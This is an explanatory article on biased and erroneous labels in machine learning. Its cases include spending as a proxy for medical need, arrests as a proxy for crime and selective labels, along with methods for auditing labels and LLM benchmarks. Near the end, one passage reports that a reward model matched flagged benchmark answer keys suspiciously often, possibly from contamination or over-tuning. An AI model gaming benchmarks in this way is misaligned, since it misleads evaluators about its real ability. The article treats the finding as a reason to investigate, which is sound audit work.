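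The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The scores looked fair when judged by spending but not when judged by illness. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

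Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

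The count of chronic conditions is also a recorded outcome, since it includes a condition only after a diagnosis. If Black patients see doctors less often than equally sick white patients, the count probably understates the gap. Blood test results don't depend on a doctor's decision to record a diagnosis, but the patient still has to come in for the test.

### What changes with the label

According to the paper's abstract, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In the simulation behind this estimate, the team repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The team used patients' actual illness in the year concerned, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance.

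A second experiment is a better guide to what a new label can achieve. The team trained three models on two-thirds of the patients, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients that each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
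|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, to 26.7%, which is still far below 46.5%. The selected patients also accounted for less of total spending, so a health system that runs the programme to save money might prefer the old label. Obermeyer and colleagues respond that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and can increase spending on routine care. Avoidable cost would therefore be a better label than total cost for saving money, and it also selects more Black patients.

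Illness is itself a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. If that is wrong, selecting patients by a perfect measure of illness would still pick the wrong people.

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, argue that fairness depends on the clinician's final decision and not on the algorithm's output alone. At this hospital, doctors' final decisions mostly followed the algorithm's scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

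### The manufacturer's response and later research

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, and kept the rest of the method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

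Some of that improvement follows from the choice of measure, since the new label included health and the test counted illnesses. The result also comes from existing records, so it shows that a different label would have reduced the gap in scores but doesn't show that hospitals later enrolled different patients. The paper announced an unpaid collaboration to develop better labels, intended for a future version of the product.

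Later researchers have used the case to test ways of finding such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a method called AEquity, which measures how learnable a label is for each group, to 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. The study compared the same three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) and reported that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased one. Developers could therefore run the check before building a full model, but only on labels they already have.

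*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost label, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That is true of a check that compares cost with use of care. But another fairly conventional check, comparing scores with blood tests separately for each race, exposed the problem.

Developers can also change the model's inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the care-management case to examine how the choice of predictors matters when the label is biased. In the invented example, Beth's distance from the clinic would help a model predict her low spending. Without that input, the model might give her the same score as Ada, which would make its spending predictions less accurate but its ranking by need better.

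### Reported pain as a label for knee damage

The error in an expert's judgement can also depend on the patient's group. Radiologists commonly grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade doesn't reflect.

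In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation by training a neural network on 2,877 people to predict patients' own pain reports from their X-rays, then testing it on 1,295 others. The network was also trained to predict the radiologists' measurements, but pain was its main target. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The table shows the same comparison as percentages, along with the gaps by income and education.

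| Gap in reported pain | Explained by the radiologists' grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

For individual patients, both measures were weak. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain, and the grade explained 10%.

Pain reports are imperfect labels too. Grote and Keeling point out that the study treats them as the ground truth and assumes that the cause of the pain lies in the knee, without giving a causal explanation. According to an article from the UNC School of Medicine, Black patients' higher rates of stress, caused by systemic racism, can contribute to their pain. Two people with identical knees might therefore report different amounts of pain, and the difference could depend on race.

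The network was given only the X-ray, which doesn't show stress, but a network trained on pain might still learn to recognise which group a patient belongs to, and predict more pain for that group. X-rays contain more incidental information than one might expect. In a study led by Dartmouth Health, models used images from the same collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The models had presumably picked up patterns that had nothing to do with the knee's condition.

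Pierson and colleagues found that the network still predicted pain within racial groups, so it wasn't only recognising race. In a more informative check, they retrained the network without any Black patients, on a set that was almost entirely white. This version had little opportunity to learn a link between race and pain, yet it explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. That part is probably damage that the grade misses. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The additional part could reflect kinds of damage that are more common among Black patients, or clues to the patient's race.

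The choice of measure could affect who gets surgery. If doctors identified severely damaged knees by the network's score instead of the grade, and classified the same number as severe, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The study couldn't test whether those patients would benefit.

### Arrest as a label for crime

Courts use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The developers can't observe every crime, so they usually train and test the tools on new arrests. Ignoring arrests of innocent people, the label combines two probabilities:

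P(re-arrest) = P(re-offence) × P(arrest if the person re-offends)

Suppose two people each have a 30% chance of committing another crime. Police arrest 40% of offenders in the first person's district and 20% in the second's. Their chances of re-arrest are then 12% and 6%, so a tool that predicts re-arrest perfectly will rate the first person as twice the risk. As with the green bananas in Google's books, the data contain only the product of two factors, in this case the chance of reoffending and the chance of being arrested for it.

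Racial minorities in the US face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police often find by looking for them. Some researchers therefore treat arrests for violent crime as a less biased measure. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato et al., 2021) shows that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes also varies with the offender's race and with characteristics of the offence.

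The best-known dataset of this kind comes from Broward County, Florida, and contains scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compared otherwise similar Black and white people in the dataset and estimated the gap in their recorded recidivism at 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method. It calls racial bias in arrests a likely cause of the gap but says the evidence isn't conclusive. Differences the dataset doesn't record could produce the same gap.

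Matching people on their criminal records doesn't solve this, because those records also consist of arrests. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) points out that two people with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of crimes. For people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, it estimates the missing offences from national surveys:

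offences = arrests / arrest rate

If 10% of a group's offences lead to arrest, 50 arrests imply about 500 offences. If 25% do, they imply 200. Errors in the survey carry over to the estimate, so a rate that is half the true one doubles it. National rates may also be wrong for a particular county. The method gives totals for groups defined by age, gender and race, but it can't show which individuals committed the unrecorded crimes. It therefore helps researchers measure bias in a tool but doesn't give a developer correct labels to train on.

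### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Some labels are missing because of an earlier decision. A defendant in jail can't commit a crime in the community, a patient who is never tested has no result, and an employer never sees the work of an applicant it rejects. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using the example of bail, where earlier decisions hide the outcomes that risk tools are designed to predict.

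*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never come into existence. An untested patient still either has the disease or doesn't, but a rejected loan applicant has no repayment record, so that label can only describe what would have happened if the lender had approved the loan.

Imagine 100 defendants whose files are identical. A judge meets them all, notices things that the files don't contain, and releases 60. Six of the 60 commit another crime, and 16 of the 40 in jail would have done so if released. The true rate for the whole group is 22%, but a model trained on the released defendants will learn that people with this file have a 10% risk. If a court used the model to justify releasing all 100, it would see more than twice as many crimes as the model predicted.

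Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone of that type has a good outcome. Retraining on the accepted people pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, because the new data contain no bad outcomes.

Researchers have several ways to handle missing outcomes, and each needs its own assumption.

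**Bounds.** Without any assumption about the 40 jailed defendants, the number of the 100 who would re-offend could be anything from 6 to 46. This range is often too wide to settle a decision.

**Weighting.** If a judge releases one in five people with a particular kind of file, an analyst can count each released person five times to stand in for the four in jail as well. This assumes that the judge's decision depended only on information in the file, apart from chance, and that the judge releases at least some people of every kind. In the example, the judge used what she saw in court, so weighting would still give 10%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) concludes more generally that if the judge sees more than the algorithm, the data only partly determine how well algorithms can perform. A single figure requires both assumptions.

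A second model can predict the missing labels for rejected people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that comparing groups only among accepted people is misleading, and uses this method to measure disparities between them. But the second model is also trained on accepted people, so it can repeat the same error.

**Comparing decision-makers.** Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70, and the court assigns cases at random. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 the algorithm rates riskiest. They know what happened to the remaining 70, so they can compare the number of new crimes in that group with the number among the 70 the strict judge released. This works even if judges use information that isn't in the files. It can't test the algorithm on the 10 defendants even the lenient judge kept in jail.

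A tool may also be used on a population that differs from the one in its training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with both problems together, and warns that selective labels can make the relationship between people's characteristics and their outcomes appear to have changed when it hasn't. A lender can get some of the missing labels by approving a few applicants at random, but a court can't easily release defendants it considers dangerous for the same purpose.

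### When there is no better label

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable. This was a reasonable conclusion for the care-management algorithm, because the hospital's database already contained diagnoses and blood tests. Other cases are harder:

| Use | Recorded label | Construct | Is there a closer label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Total spending | Medical need | Yes, in the same records |
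| Knee X-rays | Radiologist's grade | Damage that causes pain | Partly, from patients' pain reports |
| Hiring | Past hiring decisions | Success in the job | Only for people the employer hired |
| Detecting welfare fraud | Inaccurate claim | Deliberate fraud | Only with evidence of intent |
| Bail | Re-arrest | Re-offence | Not for individuals |

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, reports that Amazon's recruiting algorithm penalised applications from women's colleges, and that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used a label that covered both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes. The "poisonous" label in the mushroom dataset also merged two categories. Separating fraud from mistakes is much harder than looking up a mushroom, though, because someone has to find out what the claimant intended.

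Sometimes the only alternative to a recorded outcome is an expert's estimate. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The researchers therefore use the usual measures when the outcome is certain, and otherwise use experts' estimates of what would have happened. The estimated labels again depend on annotators who disagree, and no later event can show which of them was right.

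### What an audit can prove without the true construct

An auditor often has two recorded measures of the same thing and no access to the thing itself. Suppose both are on the same scale, and ignore individual noise. For a person in group g,

y₁ = μ + b₁g and y₂ = μ + b₂g

so y₂ − y₁ = b₂g − b₁g. The true value μ cancels out. If the difference varies between groups, the auditor has proved that at least one of the measures has a group-dependent error, but not which one. If it doesn't vary, both measures may still have the same error.

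Deciding between the measures requires knowing how each was produced. The choice was fairly easy in the hospital study, because several blood tests and blood-pressure readings supported the same conclusion, and there were known reasons why Black patients would receive less care. In the courts, the obvious second measure is often another arrest record, which is likely to have the same fault.

Coston proposes a test for a different situation, where the auditor can name an outcome the algorithm should not be predicting. The algorithm passes if it predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts the forbidden one. Before comparing them, the test recalibrates the algorithm's score separately for each outcome.

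In one example, a model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. Its AUC was 0.63 for those grades, 0.76 for passing the bar exam, 0.50 for gender and 0.89 for race. It passed the test for gender, which it predicted no better than chance, but failed it for race, which it predicted better than first-year grades.

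The failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A score with no information could be recalibrated to predict a 93% chance of being white for everyone. Its average log loss, the measure of error here, would be about 0.25 when predicting race and 0.69 when predicting a grade that splits the class in half, so the score would fail too. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed, although its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the first model. The first model's AUC of 0.89 is better evidence of a problem, since AUC doesn't depend on how common each group is.

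Coston also tested the COMPAS scores, which had an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The scores failed the test for age and narrowly failed it for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive, because the test can miss a real difference. Even a pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime, or that the scores work for defendants whom judges kept in jail, who are missing from the data.

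## How labels are audited

In an audit, a team checks whether a dataset's labels are good enough for a particular use. Many published audits only count label errors. Such a count would not reveal the merged category in the mushroom data, or the fault in using spending as a label for medical need. A fuller audit of the newspaper's toxicity labels would go like this:

1. State the construct and the intended use. Here the labels should pick out comments that drive readers away, and software will use them to hide comments.
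2. Read raw comments in their threads, next to their labels.
3. Relabel a random sample without looking at the old labels.
4. Label some of the same comments with other instruments, such as a page that shows the thread or has a "can't tell" button.
5. Compare the labels with an independent measure, such as whether readers stopped posting after a comment.
6. Score the candidate models against the corrected labels and see whether their order changes.
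7. Publish what the labels leave out, along with the corrections and the reasons for them.

Defining the construct and reading the items take little effort, and either step can end the audit early. Harvey and colleagues describe a project in which people who knew the relevant theories rated each proposed label for clarity, conciseness, practicality and fit with the theory. In their own earlier work, Harvey and colleagues looked through a crowdsourced collection of tweets in African American English and "standard" American English, found problems, and decided not to use it.

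### What a random sample of 400 can show

Suppose the auditors relabel 400 randomly chosen comments and find 40 wrong labels. The estimated error rate is p = 10%, and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The margin is nearly the same for a dataset of 20,000 comments as for one of two million. Halving it takes four times as many comments. Even if the auditors found no errors at all in 400 comments, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%.

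A sample that is large enough for the whole dataset can be too small for part of it. If 40 of the 400 comments are about disabled people and 4 of those have wrong labels, the estimated error rate for them is again 10%, but the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. A team that needs a more precise estimate for these comments has to sample more of them.

The formula also assumes that the auditors are always right. Suppose they reject 3% of the correct labels and catch 80% of the wrong ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, they will report about 10.7%, which is close. If only 1% are wrong, they will report about 3.8%, and most of the labels they reject will be correct. Having a second person check every rejected label helps most when the dataset has few wrong labels.

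In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) audited 200 randomly chosen items from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. They judged 68 of the reference queries (34%) to be wrong, so the rate for the full set is probably between 27% and 41%. BIRD's makers had already released an expert revision in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors remained in it. Other audits of BIRD have reported rates from about 7% to 53%, partly because they defined errors differently, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as wrong.

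### Finding likely errors with confident learning

Random checking is a slow way to repair a dataset. If one label in ten is wrong, a reviewer reads ten comments, on average, to find each error. Several tools therefore rank the items so that reviewers can check the most suspicious ones first.

One of the best-known auditing methods is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang built from older ideas and presented in *Confident Learning* (2019). Auditors train a model on part of the dataset and use it to predict the labels of the rest. They repeat this with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label. For each class, they then average the predicted probability of that class over all the items labeled with it. This average becomes the class's threshold.

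Suppose the newspaper has 1,000 labelled comments. The average probability of "toxic" among comments labelled toxic is 0.70, and the average probability of "not toxic" among comments labelled not toxic is 0.85. A comment labelled "not toxic" to which the model gives a 0.75 probability of being toxic passes the 0.70 threshold, so it counts as probably toxic. A comment with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 passes neither threshold, and the method leaves it out of the count. (If an item passes two thresholds, the more probable class wins.) The counts might look like this:

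| Label in the file | Probably toxic | Probably not toxic | Passed neither threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (200 comments) | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Not toxic (800 comments) | 60 | 540 | 200 |

To allow for the comments in the last column, the method scales each row up to its full size. The first row becomes 160 and 40, and the second 80 and 720. This gives an estimate of 40 + 80 = 120 wrong labels, or 12%, and about 240 toxic comments instead of the 200 in the file. Reviewers would start with the comments whose label is least probable relative to the alternative.

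Separate thresholds for each class matter because a model is often more confident about a common class than a rare one. If the method simply treated the model's highest-probability class as correct, it would tend to find too many errors in one direction.

The estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. This is doubtful for toxicity labels, because annotators miss sarcasm more often than open insults. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the annotators share, because the model learns it too.

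Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten well-known test sets. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item that the team checked, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard. The resulting error rates averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

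These rates are minimums, because nobody checked the items the method hadn't flagged. In ImageNet, the crowdworkers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the images, about half the share that the later ReImageNet project found under its own definitions. The 2,916 include 597 images for which most workers said both the original and the proposed label applied, so the original labels were incomplete rather than false. For 1,428 images, workers agreed that the proposed label should replace the original.

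Correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the models' ranking, but a small change in the mix of images did. When Northcutt and colleagues raised the share of images with wrong original labels by 6%, the small ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Larger models had reproduced more of the dataset's systematic mistakes. A company with messier data than ImageNet could therefore choose the wrong model.

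### Questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass

Many benchmarks for language models have no training set, but dozens of models have already answered their questions. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) audited seven benchmarks using 114 models' answers to about 21,000 items. Stronger models should choose the listed answer more often than weaker ones when a question is merely hard, but they may choose it less often when the answer key is wrong, because they are better at finding the right answer.

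Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, turns this into a curve for each item:

P(model matches the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The floor, c, allows for guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key. Land and Bikel first estimate every model's ability, mostly from items on which stronger models do better. They then fit two curves to each item, one that rises with ability (d fixed at 1) and one that falls (d fixed at 0). An item is suspicious if the falling curve fits better.

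Suppose 8 out of 10 weak models match the answer key on an item, but only 1 out of 10 strong models does. A curve that rises with model strength can fit these results little better than a flat line at 45%, which has an average log-likelihood of −0.69 (closer to zero is a better fit). A curve that falls from 80% to 10% has an average of −0.41. The falling curve fits better by 0.28, so the item goes on the list for review.

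One error they caught was in a question about business etiquette in Japan, where the answer marked as better said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came from mechanical rules, such as a script that accepted an answer because it met a formatting requirement, or were carried over from older datasets into the new benchmark.

The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of these to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, it judged 95% to be mislabelled, excluding subjective ones. The model made these judgements in place of human checkers, after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but if models share a mistaken belief, both the method and the check would be wrong.

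The method also needs many models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were real errors, compared with 90% with 29 models and 71% with 7. A team that doesn't want to fit curves can get most of the benefit by listing the items that the ten strongest models miss most often. Of the first 200 items on that list, 91.5% were real errors.

Some difficult questions produce the same pattern of model answers as a wrong key. Weak models seem to guess on these questions, while stronger ones converge on a tempting wrong answer. The method flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test that includes a question only if two independent experts answered it correctly. Land and Bikel assumed that these six keys were right. The models' answers alone aren't enough to tell a difficult question from a wrong key, so someone who knows the subject has to check.

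### The trap of checking only what a model got wrong

The most natural way to look for label errors is to check the items where a good model's answer differs from the label. This finds many errors quickly, but it gives no error rate for the dataset and distorts the model's score.

Suppose 100 of the newspaper's 1,000 comments have wrong labels. Its classifier disagrees with the label on 150 comments, including 60 of those 100. An auditor who checks only the 150 finds 60 wrong labels, which is 40% of the comments checked and 6% of the dataset, while the true error rate is 10%. Correcting the 60 labels raises the classifier's score from 85% to 91%, but its real accuracy is 87%, because the score still counts its answers on the other 40 mislabeled comments as correct.

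Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents, starting with questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. Zhang changed 106 entries (9.8%) and says the error rate for the whole benchmark is still unmeasured. Zhang also checked counting and listing questions less thoroughly. For roughly 95 of these, a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but Zhang couldn't prove the key wrong and left it unchanged.

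One corrected answer had listed the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the change was −60.3%. In 38 cases, Zhang reworded the question and kept the answer. For example, "total debt" can include or exclude leases, and the original annotator had picked one meaning without saying so.

The benchmark's labels had also recorded absence in two ways. Of the questions beginning "how many", 14 had the answer 0 because the thing was missing, while 56 had "Not answerable", including some with almost the same form as those answered 0. Zhang reviewed all 208 "Not answerable" questions and allowed "none" as an alternative in the 14 where the place named in the question existed and the thing was verifiably missing from it. For example, "none" is a fair answer to a question about bicycles in a photograph of a street without any, but not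 to a question about a page that the document doesn't have.

The way out of the trap is to check a random sample of the unflagged items as well:

error rate = (share flagged × error rate among flagged) + (share unflagged × error rate among unflagged)

For Land and Bikel's items, this gives 0.046 × 81% + 0.954 × 3%, or about 6.6% mislabelled or subjective. Counting only the flagged items would have given 3.7%. The 3% rate applies to more than 18,000 unflagged items, so the list missed roughly four in ten of the problems.

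### Language models as assistants to reviewers

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) combines a full human review with a test of whether a language model could have reduced the work. FOLIO and MALLS pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic. For example, "Every dog barks" becomes ∀x (Dog(x) → Barks(x)), which means that for any x, if x is a dog, then x barks.

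Two reviewers with mathematical training found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the 275 items in FOLIO's validation set and in 42 of the first 100 items in MALLS's test set. The MALLS figure may not represent the whole test set, because the first 100 items aren't a random sample. The FOLIO figure may overstate how often individual sentences are wrong, because 73 of the items are stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as wrong if any of its formulas is wrong. If errors occur independently across sentences, an error rate of about 27% per sentence would be enough to produce the 42.5%.

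The reviewers also marked 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items as ambiguous, meaning that more than one formula was defensible. With the corrected datasets, three language models scored 11 to 23 points higher. Gemma 4's score on FOLIO, for example, rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. The reviewers had also cleaned up the vocabulary of predicates that the models had to use, which may explain some of the gain.

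To test the assistant, Brunello and colleagues showed a model each sentence with its formula. The model answered "yes", "no" or "?" and proposed a new formula unless it answered "yes". A reviewer would then check unusable outputs first, then the "?" items, the "no" items and finally the "yes" items. In a simulation with Gemma 4, the reviewer had to see 20% of the items before 90% of FOLIO's formulas were right, but would have had to see 76% if reviewing the original formulas in random order. For MALLS, seeing 5% of the items was enough to reach 90%.

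Better ordering explains only part of this. Five reviews can repair at most 5 of the 42 wrong formulas in MALLS, so the model's own rewrites, which no reviewer had read, must have repaired at least 27 more to bring the number down to 10. The simulated reviewer also never made a mistake, whereas real annotators often adopt a model's suggestion. On a third dataset, whose 213 formulas were all already correct, the procedure lowered accuracy by up to 5 points. A team should therefore test such an assistant on items with known answers before trusting its rewrites.

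### Matching the remedy to the problem

Auditors who find a problem need to know its source, because retraining annotators, for example, won't help if the thread is missing. The remedies below mostly come from Harvey and colleagues, who suggest them for the five sources of problems they identify.

| Source | A sign of it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Annotators withdraw the label when they see it again | Training, feedback, or removing careless annotators |
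| Ambiguity | Annotators explain their labels by different readings of the guidelines | Clearer instructions or a revised scheme |
| Impossibility | Annotators choose "can't tell" | Restoring the missing information or dropping the item |
| Subjectivity | Annotators differ from one another but repeat their own answers | Clearer instructions if the team wants one standard; otherwise keeping every vote |
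| Identity | The answers came from someone, or something, the team didn't want | Removing those annotators and recruiting others |

Trying a second annotation setup helps to identify the source of disagreement. If annotators disagree less when they can see the conversation thread, its absence was causing some of the disagreement.

To separate ambiguity from subjectivity, Harvey and colleagues recommend asking the same annotators again after some time. The evidence for this use is weak, because Abercrombie and colleagues found no significant relationship between annotators' consistency and the type of item. They also searched more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found retests in only 56. Many of the 80,000 involve no annotation, but 56 is still very few for the whole field, and more than half of those were about machine translation.

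Of those 56 papers, 15 didn't give enough information to work out how long the annotators had waited before labeling the items again. Most of the rest repeated the items within the same session, when people may remember their answers. Two of the papers compared different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. In Abercrombie and colleagues' own retest after two weeks, the most consistent of the 16 annotators repeated 81.5% of their answers and the least consistent 67.5%, so removing a few careless annotators would not have eliminated the inconsistency.

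### Independent measures and rankings

An independent measure can reveal an error that all the annotators share. The auditors should choose the measure before they see the results. If the newspaper's team tried ten outcomes that had nothing to do with its labels, it would have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation at the usual 5% level. For this reason, Harvey and colleagues suggest registering the prediction in advance.

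Auditors can also test whether labels contain unintended information. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a model could identify which annotator had produced an example in widely used tests of language understanding. Those datasets captured the annotators' habits as well as the skill they were supposed to test.

Whether label errors matter for choosing a model depends on how close the models' scores are. On BIRD, the top systems are only 1 to 3 points apart. Zhou and colleagues used a program that combines the answers of several language models to estimate that 37% of the whole development set has errors. This estimate is less certain than the 34% from their random audit, but the two agree within the margin of error. They calculate that with a 37% error rate, scores within about 5 points of each other don't reliably show which system is better. They could not reliably distinguish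 the leading system from the next 20.

Known errors can also expose a suspicious score. Most of the reward models in Land and Bikel's panel chose the listed answer on about 38% of the flagged preference items, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B chose it on 78%. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel had no access to the training data and treat the figure as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

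### Publishing what the labels leave out

The best-known format for documenting a dataset is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. It is a list of questions for the dataset's makers about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, what uses it suits and who maintains it. One question is whether they kept the raw data as well as the cleaned and labelled version. Users can tell from the answer whether relabelling is possible.

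Such documentation appears to be far from routine. Harvey and colleagues cite six papers on documentation practices but report that many papers still don't describe their annotation process at all. This finding offers little evidence about how well datasheets work when people do fill them in.

A record of corrections is useful to someone who wants to dispute a particular label. For nearly all of the 106 changes, Zhang published the old entry, the new one and the page or arithmetic that justifies the change. Zhang discloses that thirteen entries from the first round of review have no reason attached. Harvey and colleagues propose shared repositories where people could post the results of informal checks they already make but rarely publish.

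European Union law will require some of this. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. Developers must document how they prepared the data, including any labelling, and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer that predicts medical need from spending would have to state in writing its assumption that spending reflects need. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test of whether the assumption is true.

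The duty was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the part of the Act containing Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. For AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay leaves time for technical standards that will set out how developers can comply. The newspaper's comment filter would probably not count as high-risk, so its owners would not have to write down what they meant by "toxic".
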